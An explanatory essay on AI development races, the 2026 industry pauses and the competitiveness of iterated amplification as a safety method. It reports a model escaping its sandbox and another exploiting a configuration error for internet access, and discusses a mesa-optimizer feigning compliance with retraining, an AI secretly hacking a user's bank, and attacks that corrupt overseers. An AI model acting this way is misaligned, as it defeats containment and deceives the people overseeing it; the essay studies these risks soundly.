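The race argument is most pessimistic if every developer gains by rushing, whatever the others do. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both sides would be better off if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting. In March 2026, Carlsmith argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that AI may be different, because a country that wins the race may still be destroyed by the AI it built.

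In Carlsmith's example, a country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) first, and a 60 per cent chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 per cent. Carlsmith gave no values for the futures in which humanity survives. Suppose the country values a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 40, a shared one at 70, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. The country's average results are then as follows.

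| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

A country does better to rush if its rival rushes and to hold back if its rival holds back, even with no treaty to enforce restraint. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. Both countries may end up rushing or both may hold back, and the outcome can depend on what each expects of the other. A country that assumes its rival will rush may rush in response, and so lead the rival to do the same.

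The friendlier result depends on how the country values each future. If it valued a future led by its rival at less than about 11, and a shared future halfway between that and one it led itself, it would do better by rushing in every case. Suppose holding back means using a safe method that gives up some of the benefits of AI. The size of that loss has a similar effect. If the method gives up a tenth of the benefits, the 63 falls to about 57 and restraint is still the better choice. If it gives up more than about a fifth, the figure drops below 50 and each side does better by rushing. So even where cooperation is possible, Christiano was right that giving up more of the benefits makes it harder.

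Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real situation is this favourable. Some governments or companies may not believe in the danger, and they would rush no matter what others did. A developer acting alone can slow down only while its lead lasts, and if developers race to build up leads, all of the leads may be short. A developer can also drop out, but the others would go on creating the risk.

Delay also does harm, which Carlsmith tries to estimate. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, but maybe not for decades. This supports spending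 extra time on safety, but gives weaker support to a method that stays expensive for ever. Carlsmith also rejects the idea that safety researchers should abandon technical work to campaign for restraint.

Regulation could in principle remove the competitive problem, since a requirement that applies to every developer puts none of them at a disadvantage. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about regulation within a single country. He would require AI companies to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and have a neutral third party approve them. In 2017, Christiano called enforcing such controls domestically a huge headache and thought the international problem even worse, because a country that slowed its own industry risked being overtaken. Carlsmith also finds the international case much harder, because no world government exists to enforce a rule,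 and he isn't sure one would be desirable. But advanced AI depends on large numbers of chips from a specialised supply chain, which gives governments something they can control.

Political will might also change. Christiano told AI Impacts that people don't want to build unaligned AI, which was a big part of why he didn't expect them to. He also said that the clearer the danger became, the more they could do about it.

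### What developers did in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes a situation much like the one Christiano had predicted, in which each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing progress across all the leading developers, rather than asking their employers to slow down alone.

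Within weeks, one company did slow down alone. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the industry's mood to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement.

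On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described their new position as safety over growth, even at a cost. This is evidence that competitors are willing to discuss restraint, but much weaker evidence that they would accept it, because a lab can endorse a slowdown without giving up any sales.

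OpenAI paused training again that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the headline of the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI itself decided when to resume. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

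Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a developer will sacrifice speed for safety, because no accident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on iterated amplification with Christiano and Shlegeris, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November to January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic wanted to meet a higher safety standard before it began. It had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

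Competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. A week later, in *AI #197*, he judged Astra 6.2 more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and said he was still mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He is only one customer, but his choice shows how quickly a developer can lose business when its model performs worse, whatever the reason.

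The companies didn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. Amodei wanted Congress to consider independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a new model to build the next. He argued that only a legal requirement could ensure everyone complied. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before each new step. The labs had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September, but Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the September calls. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that legislators did have proposals, with Californian plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs, and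 a revised federal bill.

Large companies may also have selfish reasons to want regulation. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", because big labs can absorb fixed costs that small companies can't. A fixed cost easily meets Christiano's falling-share standard, but it can still take up most of a small developer's budget, which is Sacks's objection. An exemption for small developers would solve that problem but give them a cost advantage. According to Ya Libnan, safety advocates have long warned that smaller models carry risks too, especially those that people can download and alter.

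### A pause and a permanent surcharge

The 2026 pauses show that leading developers will sometimes accept a delay while their rivals continue. That counts against the most pessimistic version of the race argument, in which no developer ever gives up an advantage. But the least cautious developer might still refuse to delay, and the race argument still applies if even one developer refuses.

The delays were also small compared with a permanent cost. Eleven days is 3 per cent of a year, and six weeks is about 12 per cent. A company may recover some of the lost time, and Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing during Anthropic's delay and would make up part of it. A safe method that uses 12 per cent more computation adds that amount to every training run and every answer for as long as people use it. The company can't recover that money later, and a rival that skips the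 method can always charge less.

A pause is also easier to defend than a permanently more expensive method. OpenAI could point to a model that had reached the internet and a list of faults to repair, and it could resume once it had repaired them. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before it announced its delay, so it could afford to wait. A company using a permanently more expensive method would have to justify the expense to customers every year, including years in which nothing went wrong. Kokotajlo expected iterated amplification to make models worse or more expensive, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to sell such a model in order to pause.

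## Why might human-style decomposition fall short of end-to-end training?

Most of the reasons for expecting iterated amplification to make models worse or more expensive concern the tree of questions. The tree can use only what people can put into words, divide up and pass on, and end-to-end training doesn't have this limit. In March 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018), he listed obstacles that he thought might make it fail. The first was that some important parts of thinking might be "too big to safely learn from a human" and also impossible to break down safely, though he didn't claim to know that such parts exist.

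Some tasks may be impossible to decompose, so no tree of workers, however large, would find the answer. Others may be possible to decompose but take too much work, because the tree needs a thousand workers to do what one person could. Distillation might solve this second problem, since only the fast distilled model has to be competitive, not the slow tree. It can't help with tasks that are impossible to decompose, because the model would have no good answers to learn from.

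When a commenter asked Christiano how much overhead would worry him, he said that a constant multiple of the unaligned system's cost, such as one or ten times, would make him pessimistic. If overhead grew faster than that cost, he would consider the approach doomed.

### Skills with no steps to hand out

The French sentence "Son avocat lui a posé un lapin" means that a man's lawyer stood him up. Suppose a tree of workers translates it, and each worker sees only one phrase. The worker with "son avocat" can't tell whether it means "his lawyer" or "his avocado". Another turns "a posé" into "put", and a third turns "un lapin" into "a rabbit", so the combined translation is about a rabbit. A phrase book would fix this mistake, because the idiom is common. It wouldn't help anyone judge whether "stood him up" suits the tone of the passage better than "never showed", a difference that a good translator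 feels and often can't explain.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses translation as an example of an ability that people can't break into pieces, and credits the example to Wei Dai. Someone who has seen many phrases alongside their translations builds a mental model of how one language maps onto the other. She may be able to use that model only by applying it to a sentence, and she can't delegate its steps to others because she doesn't know what they are.

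Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, compared this kind of knowledge to the connection weights deep inside a large neural network. The only way to access it is to supply the kind of input the network learned from, which for translation means whole sentences and their context. A tree of fluent translators who each see one phrase therefore can't use most of what they know. A network trained end to end on millions of whole sentences avoids this problem because it learns the patterns without anyone having to state them.

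Christiano proposed to keep breaking tasks down and accepted that the quality of translation would fall. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and be able to recommend only that the user consult a dictionary. He wrote that this would in effect replace the original human with an "impoverished overseer" who could respond only to the billion most common queries.

He replied that a system can relearn what its overseer has lost. If it can make good use of outside sources, including human experts, it can study French from them and store what it learns. He thought the stored knowledge could be as rich as what an ordinary model would have learned. Using outside sources still means weighing their benefits against their risks, so he claimed only to have separated that problem from that of training the system.

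Dai doubted that this would help. If the amplified system contributes only literal-minded steps, it isn't clear why anyone would use it to learn French when ordinary machine learning could do so directly. Learning from outside experts also brings back the original choice between large pieces, where the system risks corrupting the experts and then copying the corrupted version, and small pieces, which leave out the information the system was meant to learn. The first objection is more damaging to competitiveness, because a developer who pays for decomposition as well as the training a rival uses will always pay more than the rival.

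A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* took the point further, arguing that a rival could also run iterated amplification but divide tasks into bigger pieces, and its system would translate better. Developers could then divide tasks finely enough to make the method aligned, or use bigger pieces to match the best performance, but they couldn't do both. Christiano answered that he was trying to compete only with learning by reward and the methods behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Copying human expertise raised different problems, and he didn't think they all had clean answers.

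That answer defends the method by weakening the competitiveness requirement. It also fits poorly with the broader goal he gave later, in his comments on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, of competing with deep learning in general. In those comments, he thought it plausible that deep imitation learning would be "the way things go". If so, the competing system would be trained to imitate people, and a method that produced a worse translator would fail to compete with it.

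### Creative search

People also solve problems by insight. Someone thinks about a question for hours or years, and then an answer suddenly comes to her. Another exchange under *Prize for probable problems* was about how a tree of workers could reproduce this when the person doesn't know what guided her search. Unlike translation, a search can always be decomposed somehow, because workers can divide up all the possible answers and check each one. But there are usually far too many answers to check.

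Christiano pointed to AlphaZero, which can't examine every line of play either. Like AlphaGo Zero, it alternates search with imitation instead. He argued that if a system can learn to be creative by trial and error, amplification can learn creativity in the same way. The hard part is searching without also selecting for something harmful.

The commenter wasn't satisfied, and gave an example with strings of ones and zeros. Suppose a model has to find which of the 1,024 ten-digit strings passes some test. It has become quick at this because it has learned that the first digit is nearly always predictable from the question. H now wants an eleven-digit string, so she asks one copy of the model to search the strings that start with 0 and another to search those that start with 1. The shortcut no longer helps, because H has already fixed the first digit, and each copy has to search 1,024 strings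 the slow way. H could have divided the work better if she had known about the shortcut, but it is hidden in the model's weights.

Another commenter suggested that H first ask the model how likely each half is to contain a solution, and then search the likelier half. The model can learn to answer that question well without being able to explain its answers, much as Go programs learn to estimate who is winning. This speeds up the average search but not the worst case, and it captures only shortcuts that improve the estimate. The reply was that not every shortcut has to survive, as long as enough do to make each round's search a little deeper. Nobody in the exchange knew whether enough would, so both sides could only guess how much search creative work would require under decomposition.

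### Problems that need one mind

Some problems are hard to divide because every part affects every other. Suppose a city wants its 20 bus routes to connect well, and each worker checks one of the 190 pairs of routes. A worker who moves the number 14 by five minutes so that it meets the number 22 at the hospital may break its connections with the other 18 routes, which other workers have just checked. A scheduler who knows the whole timetable can see that moving one route would fix six connections and break two, but a worker who sees only one pair can't.

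Yudkowsky put a much harder case to Christiano. He imagined clever workers who start out knowing only arithmetic. Each has one day, just about enough to understand algebra, before a new worker replaces her. Yudkowsky asked how any number of these workers could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that takes account of how the slope of the error changes. He chose it because he could think of no everyday comparison that would explain it to someone who hasn't learned calculus, the way acceleration explains a second derivative. Without one, no worker could write a note about the idea that the next day's worker would understand well enough to use.

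He conceded that the workers might succeed by blindly carrying out a program, like a dog trained to operate a computer. But then the reasoning would happen in the program. Even if the workers were all kind and honest, it would make no difference, because none of them would know what the program was doing.

Christiano's answer, in a related discussion, was that a large number of workers can share the problem, each holding a small part and answering questions about it. In the bus case, 20 workers could each look after one route's timetable, and anyone considering a change could ask them about its effects. If every change means rechecking all 190 pairs of routes, 50 changes take 9,500 checks, which is slow but eventually solves the problem. Christiano called it an open question whether spreading a problem out like this would work for difficult thinking in general.

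He was more confident about mathematics. Workers can pass each other anything that people can write down formally, and intuition mostly lets someone reach a conclusion faster than the formal steps would. On this view, the tree can handle Yudkowsky's example but needs a lot of computation to do so, which distillation can deal with.

Human-style decomposition deals better with using an idea than with inventing one. Workers can easily pass on a formula once somebody has written it, but Yudkowsky wanted to know who would write it. Christiano thought that even people with little time each would eventually arrive at good enough answers. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a system of workers with below-average intelligence, who each had one day, would ever invent the wheel. Neither had evidence. Christiano described the dispute as being about how far people can decompose thinking, and wanted to settle it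 by testing simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

He recognised that his answer about formulas also leaves the safety half of the challenge unanswered. Workers who apply a theory they don't understand may be unable to tell whether it only makes predictions or also steers towards some result.

The two men differed less about how much of a slowdown would be acceptable. Yudkowsky would have taken a practical interest in amplification if, among other conditions, the slowdown were closer to 20 times than a million. Christiano agreed that a million was unacceptable and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom his approach. So a tree that can solve a problem is of little use to him unless training can remove nearly all of the slowdown.

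### Small pieces are safer and carry less

Large pieces preserve more of what people know, which is a reason to give each worker as much as she can read, but Christiano wanted small ones for security. In *Universality and security amplification*, he worried about attacks, meaning messages that make a normally cooperative worker stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might persuade her to sabotage the work. Adding more copies of her doesn't help, because the same argument will persuade them all.

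A larger tree also gives an attack more chances to corrupt a worker. If each worker had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of meeting a corrupting message, a tree of 29,524 workers would have about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one corrupted worker, who could then pass the message on to the others.

William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, named the two ways of running the tree in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). A *high-bandwidth overseer* is a person who gets between fifteen minutes and a day with a task and may look at as much of it as she can in that time. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may look only at inputs from a limited list. She can pass other material to copies of herself but can't read it.

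The list is short enough for people to check that nothing on it is an attack. Christiano felt fairly safe with 10⁸ (100 million) possible inputs and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, but didn't know where between them attacks would start to appear. He chose the lower figure by estimating how much testing a small team could do. A person who writes a query every 30 seconds in a 40-hour week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that deliberately looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as picking queries at random, so the team could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random queries. These estimates are his intuitions and aren't based on experiments.

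Saunders worked out roughly how much a worker could see in each case.

| What the worker sees | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The worker at the safe end can only take in short inputs, such as the question "what does a new bus cost to keep running" or the seven words of ordinary French about the lawyer and his rabbit. The city's maintenance budget and the paragraph that sets the tone for the French are too long.

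Christiano also tried to say exactly when splitting a question makes it simpler. He imagined a process that picks questions at random, and wrote µ(Q) for the chance that it picks the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so a rarer question is more complex. Half the time, the process picks some larger question and then takes one of the N smaller questions that come up in answering it. A smaller question Q′ that comes up in the course of many different larger ones is therefore quite likely to be picked, and its complexity is low. Christiano showed that Q′ is sure to be simpler than the question it came from if that question accounts for no more than 1 in 2N of the total probability of all the larger questions that could have led to it. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1 in 32. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquestion has to throw away about five bits of information about where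 it came from.

In the bus example, the question about a new bus's running costs meets Christiano's definition because a worker who gets it can't guess which of many transport questions it came from. "Should the 14 wait for the 22 at the hospital on Sundays?" is probably more useful, but it may well fail to meet the definition because it could hardly have come from anything except this city's timetable. Christiano was sure that his definition wasn't the right one and expected somebody to improve on it. But any definition of this kind will favour questions that reveal little about the larger problem, and a translator or a scheduler needs to know about that problem.

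Saunders concluded that if a low-bandwidth overseer's list of inputs is finite, somebody could record her response to each one and replace her with the resulting table. So anyone who thinks a task can't be done by consulting a table over and over should also think that a low-bandwidth overseer couldn't do it. Humans would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from that instead of learning to reason from humans in the ordinary sense.

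A table can be powerful because enough very simple steps can add up to any computation. Eric Langlois, who won $3,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, argued that Christiano's tree can in principle run any program. That makes it hard to call any computable task impossible for a low-bandwidth tree, provided that somebody knows which program to run. Langlois saw this as a problem, because each worker might see only harmless fragments while the tree as a whole ran a malicious program that an attacker had hidden in the input. Smaller fragments might make the program harder to notice.

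Dai asked why anyone would use people in this case. If they are only "human transistors" carrying out a mechanical procedure, a developer could write the procedure as an ordinary program. Christiano gave two reasons, and thought the first mattered more. First, the procedure might work but be far too slow, in which case iterated amplification could turn it into something competitive. Second, people working with small inputs can still express much more than a programmer can by hand.

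Christiano also had an example of a skill that seems to need the whole input but may not. Saunders reports that Christiano had played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about what a picture shows, in front of a judge who can't see it. One player says it's a cat because it has pointed ears. She defends this by saying that two lines meet at an angle of about 60 degrees, then makes simpler and simpler claims until the players disagree about one pixel, which the judge may then look at. Christiano believed that the honest player wins quite easily. He inferred that a tree could recognise the cat by working through the same claims in reverse, from pixels up to ears.

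Three informal rounds are weak evidence. They are also better evidence about whether decomposition is possible than about how much work it takes, because both players could see the picture. The honest player already knew where the ears were and had to defend only the claims that her opponent disputed. A tree that starts from the pixels has to find the ears by searching a great many places in a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

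Saunders became more nervous about the approach when he realised that Christiano meant the low-bandwidth version. He saw three reasons to keep working on the high-bandwidth version. First, Christiano thought other training techniques might make the final model secure even if its overseer wasn't, so people could keep using larger pieces and lose less ability. Second, if high-bandwidth oversight worked, researchers might be able to break its pieces down into low-bandwidth ones. Third, it might serve as a stopgap on limited tasks, for a limited time. Christiano hoped to find a small set of simple reasoning steps that is enough to build everything else. In *Universality and security amplification*, he estimated that if amplification works well, it is equally likely to use a set that researchers understand or a messier one learned from humans, at about 50 per cent each.

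### Leaving the leading recipe

Kokotajlo (2019), in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, raised a problem that would remain even if people could decompose every task with little effort. He conjectured that the most advanced AI will come from the leading algorithms and architectures, and that its developers will train it towards the leading objectives on the leading data or in the leading environments. Under this conjecture, any method that departs from one of these will be much less competitive, though he had no measurements of the difference.

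Iterated amplification can use whatever architecture is best, but it trains the model to match an amplified overseer, using questions and answers that the overseer produces. If the conjecture is right, a model trained from scratch on this data will perform worse than one trained end to end.

Kokotajlo imagined that the best route to general intelligence was to evolve a population of giant networks in varied video games. In his scenario, the networks become as clever as dogs, then chimpanzees two years later, and then a person with an IQ of 80 two years after that. A system trained only by debating before human judges, his example of a safety method, would miss everything the games taught.

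The developer could instead train a model with the leading method and then retrain it to fit the safety method. This keeps the model's ability but may begin with a *misaligned mesa-optimizer*, a trained model that pursues an aim its developers didn't intend. A capable enough model might pretend to comply with the retraining to protect that aim. So the developer has to either accept a worse model or deliberately build an unsafe one and hope to correct it.

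One commenter replied that language may be rich enough to teach all the high-level thinking people want from AI, in which case a method that trains only on text would lose little. The commenter thought this assumption was probably true but said that people who relied on it often failed to state it. Another commenter doubted that predicting text would be enough and suggested training two systems together, one that acts in the world and one that answers questions about what the first knows. Every training step would change both, so they could improve together.

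Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, would have been nearly as good if it had also been learning to answer questions. The commenter replied that a network only slightly larger than AlphaStar was reasonably likely to be able to do both, and that training could probably find such a network in only slightly more time. The training would have to bring out what the model knows, including things nobody can check, which is a separate difficulty. These predictions are conjectures too, but Kokotajlo welcomed them because researchers could test them.

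He softened his claim after the discussion. If the leading systems don't pursue aims of their own, retraining them is much less dangerous and the dilemma mostly disappears. An undated update in the same thread says that this probably proved true of language models that had only been pretrained, and that its author had been right to have some doubt but had doubted too much.

The update is encouraging for retraining, but it doesn't show whether departing from the leading training method puts a developer at a large disadvantage. It also doesn't cover models that developers train further with rewards until they can carry out long tasks on their own. InstructGPT provides a little evidence that retraining can preserve capabilities, since it ended up losing little on standard tests. But its feedback came from people who looked at whole answers. Retraining on the output of a decomposition tree that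 had lost the ability to use French might do more harm.

### Better at some things than others

Decomposition probably wouldn't weaken every skill equally. A system that learned from small pieces might be excellent at comparing maintenance budgets, where people can write down every step, and poor at noticing that a polite letter from a residents' group is a threat to sue. Dai thought the weak skills would include some that matter for safety. A person who wants to help someone forms a picture of them, works out what they probably mean, and balances their request against their other wishes, mostly without being able to explain how. Without these skills, Dai argued, the overseer would take requests too literally and miss their ambiguity.

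In one of Dai's examples, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know that the user would think this wrong. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence that developers could probably avoid. He was aiming for an AI that tries to do what its users want and lets them correct it, though such an AI can still make mistakes. He didn't expect the small set of reasoning steps it began with to be good at understanding people, but he hoped the AI would get better at this as amplification continued.

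Dai saw a danger both early and late in that process. Early on, the AI would have to improvise a way to learn what people value, without the expectations about other people that humans partly inherit and partly pick up over a lifetime. Later, it would have to improve that method, and might be worse at this than people are, because nobody understands how people do it. Doing well in one period wouldn't guarantee doing well in the other.

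Christiano answered that by this count there were thousands of separate risks, one for each important human ability that might not carry over, such as negotiating treaties, making laws and foreseeing problems five years ahead. Dai thought most of these were less worrying because evolution had no special reason to make people good at tasks like writing laws for large societies, so an AI might rediscover the necessary skills about as fast as it made progress elsewhere. Judging what people value is different because people are the standard. An AI that settled on the wrong way of learning human values might never find out, and it would need good judgement about values to plan well in other fields too.

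This weakness is plausible, but Dai had no estimate of its size, and Christiano pointed to factors that might offset it. How well a human-level AI understands people might depend mostly on the model's capacity and on what developers ask it to predict, in which case the early rounds of amplification would matter little. Christiano conceded that even if his approach worked, moral progress might fall behind other kinds of progress because people hadn't managed to automate it, and dangerous misunderstandings might become more common. He wanted an AI that could at least discuss this risk sensibly with its users and act with its own limits in mind. Dai doubted that an AI with an improvised understanding of values would know those limits.

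Uneven ability also makes it harder to judge whether a system is competitive, because buyers don't all want the same skills. A city might use an aligned system to estimate the cost of its bus network but still pay for an unaligned one to predict which changes its residents would tolerate.

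## How can a slow process of decomposition produce a fast model?

Proponents of iterated amplification argue that the tree of questions can be slow because it only produces training examples for the distilled model. Customers would use the distilled model, so only that model has to compete. Christiano made this argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). A commenter had objected that finding ideas by brute-force search meant giving up on matching rivals for speed. Christiano replied that the amplification process "is not intended to be competitive, that's the whole point of iterated amplification".

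Nobody runs the whole tree of questions, because the current model answers each subquestion directly instead of splitting it further. Christiano thought a clumsy way of splitting questions would mean more rounds of amplification, but he expected training speed to depend mostly on how fast the model could learn new things.

The same commenter worried about branches that need each other's results. In the bus example, the worker who estimates costs may need to know what the worker on routes has found. Christiano replied that she can ask the route question again herself. In a real tree, asking again would repeat every question beneath that one, perhaps thousands, but a distilled model needs only one more call.

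### From 19,531 calls to one

Suppose every question about the bus network splits into five smaller ones, and the splitting goes on for six levels below the top question. If each question takes one call, the whole tree takes

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 calls.

A seventh level would bring the total to 97,656.

With distillation, the developer works up from the bottom of the tree. The first model learns to answer the simplest questions, which a person can answer alone. Producing an example for the next level up then takes six calls, one to the model that imitates H and five to the first model to answer the subquestions. A second model learns from these examples and answers the five subquestions for the level above. After six such rounds, one call to the latest model gives an answer that would have taken 19,531 calls with the full tree.

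Working level by level also greatly reduces the number of calls needed for training. Making 10,000 top-level examples with full trees would take 195 million calls, while making 10,000 examples at each of the seven levels takes 370,000. Another level would multiply the first figure by five but add only 60,000 to the second.

All this assumes that distillation loses no ability. Losses raise the cost of training even when each round gains more than it loses, which is Nguyen's condition. If each round adds 5 points of ability and loses 1, the developer gains 24 points in six rounds. If each round loses 4, the same gain takes 24 rounds. If each round loses 5, ability doesn't increase, however many rounds the developer pays for.

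### What the extra training costs

The six calls behind each training example still take compute. Each call is a forward pass, in which the network computes an answer. A training pass also has to work out how to adjust the network, so suppose, for illustration, that it takes three times as much compute as a call. If all the calls are the same length and each uses 1 unit of compute, a rival with ready-made examples uses 3 units to train on each one. A developer using amplification uses 6 units to make the example and 3 to train on it, which triples the compute needed for training.

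Perhaps only a tenth of the examples need decomposition, and the developer can get the rest at the same cost as the rival. The average cost per example is then 3.6 units, a fifth more than the rival's.

Alignment takes two-thirds of the training computation in the first version and a sixth in the second, however large the training run, so neither meets the falling-share standard. The second version also falls short of the 90 per cent efficiency that Nguyen attributed to Christiano. It would reach 90 per cent only if no more than one example in eighteen needed decomposition.

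Alignment's share of the computation would fall if the number of decomposed examples grew more slowly than the training run. If a million were enough for a run of any size, alignment would take a sixth of the computation in a run of ten million examples and 0.2 per cent in a run of a billion. A developer might limit the number of decomposed examples by training mostly on ordinary data and using decomposition for a short final stage. But larger models are supposed to answer harder questions, and teaching them to do so may take more decomposed examples.

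The developer pays for training once, and the finished model costs no more to run than a rival model. If the rival's developer spends 100 units on training and 900 on answering customers' questions, a method that triples the training cost raises the lifetime total from 1,000 to 1,200. A method that looks uncompetitive during training may therefore be only 20 per cent more expensive overall, provided enough people use the model.

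These calculations leave out any disadvantage from making distillation safe. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought this disadvantage would be the larger one. He argued that developers limited to training methods people can trust will probably get much worse models than a rival who can use any method. He compared how long OpenAI would need to build a generally capable agent by iterated amplification, using only safe imitation for distillation, with how long it would need if it could use any method. He gave a 5 per cent chance that the restricted approach would take at most twice as long, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take at most 100 times as long.

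Christiano was far more hopeful. In 2017 he gave the basic strategy a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually training safe agents as good as the best ones trained by reward. The commenter said he knew of no strong evidence either way, and the gap between the two estimates suggests that nobody knew much.

### AlphaGo Zero still searched

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known case of a slow process training a fast model. Its network learns to predict the moves that its own search chooses. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a search that runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue before each move. The network also estimates who will win, and training shifts that estimate towards the actual result of each game.

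The first version started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with 4 specialised chips, while the older program used 48.

AlphaGo Zero's training used up to 1,600 calls to make each example, compared with six in the calculation above. It was still competitive because nobody had equally good examples that took less compute to make. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted human moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The calls needed to make examples are an alignment tax only if a rival can get the same results without them.

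But AlphaGo Zero still used search after training. For a final tournament, Silver and colleagues trained a larger network for 40 days and tested it with and without search. They rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75 per cent chance of winning.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
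| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Distillation made the network strong even without search. When it chose the move it assigned the highest probability, with no lookahead, it played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors. But the same network with search was rated 2,130 Elo points higher, so the distilled network alone would have had almost no chance of beating the version with search.

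The claim that only the distilled model has to compete therefore depends on how rivals use their models. If they also answer in a single step, the claim holds. If a rival lets its model search or deliberate first, the aligned system probably has to do something similar, which adds computation to every answer. Christiano allowed for this when he compared his scheme with AlphaGo Zero. In the simplest form of the scheme, the amplified system chooses actions by calling the distilled model many times, just as AlphaGo Zero doesn't take its moves directly from its network. In the bus example, each answer takes six calls instead of one, though still far fewer than 19,531.

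The fixed rule for winning also makes Go an easier case than a bus network. As a commenter pointed out to Christiano, even two players who move at random will finish a game, and one of them will win. The result corrects the neural network however bad its judgement is. If H asks five copies of X about a bus network and all five are wrong in the same way, she can't tell from their answers. The process starts soundly with questions she can answer alone, but on harder questions each model learns from answers that earlier models helped to produce. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable.

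Yudkowsky described how the process could fail without such a rule. He imagined a network that chooses better Go moves the longer it runs, up to a point. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs that network for longer, and repeats the process. If the original network could never become a master however long it ran, its copies won't either, and without a score there is no signal that they have stopped improving.

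Search also provides something to learn from at every step. Dwarkesh Patel makes this point in his introduction to *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode about building AlphaGo from scratch with modern tools. He says that simple forms of reward training for language models must identify which of more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes) led to a right answer, whereas AlphaGo's search suggests a better move every turn. Iterated amplification could share this advantage, because it supplies a training answer for each subquestion as well as for the final question. Whether those answers are better than the model's own depends on how well H splits the question.

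### The 2018 experiment

The experiments that Christiano and colleagues published in 2018 were partly a response to doubts about stability. They tested whether a model could learn this way without being told the right answers. The researchers chose five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly, so they could check the results and train an ordinary model on correct answers for comparison. The amplified model learned only from answers it had helped to produce, though whoever split the questions could look up basic facts about each puzzle.

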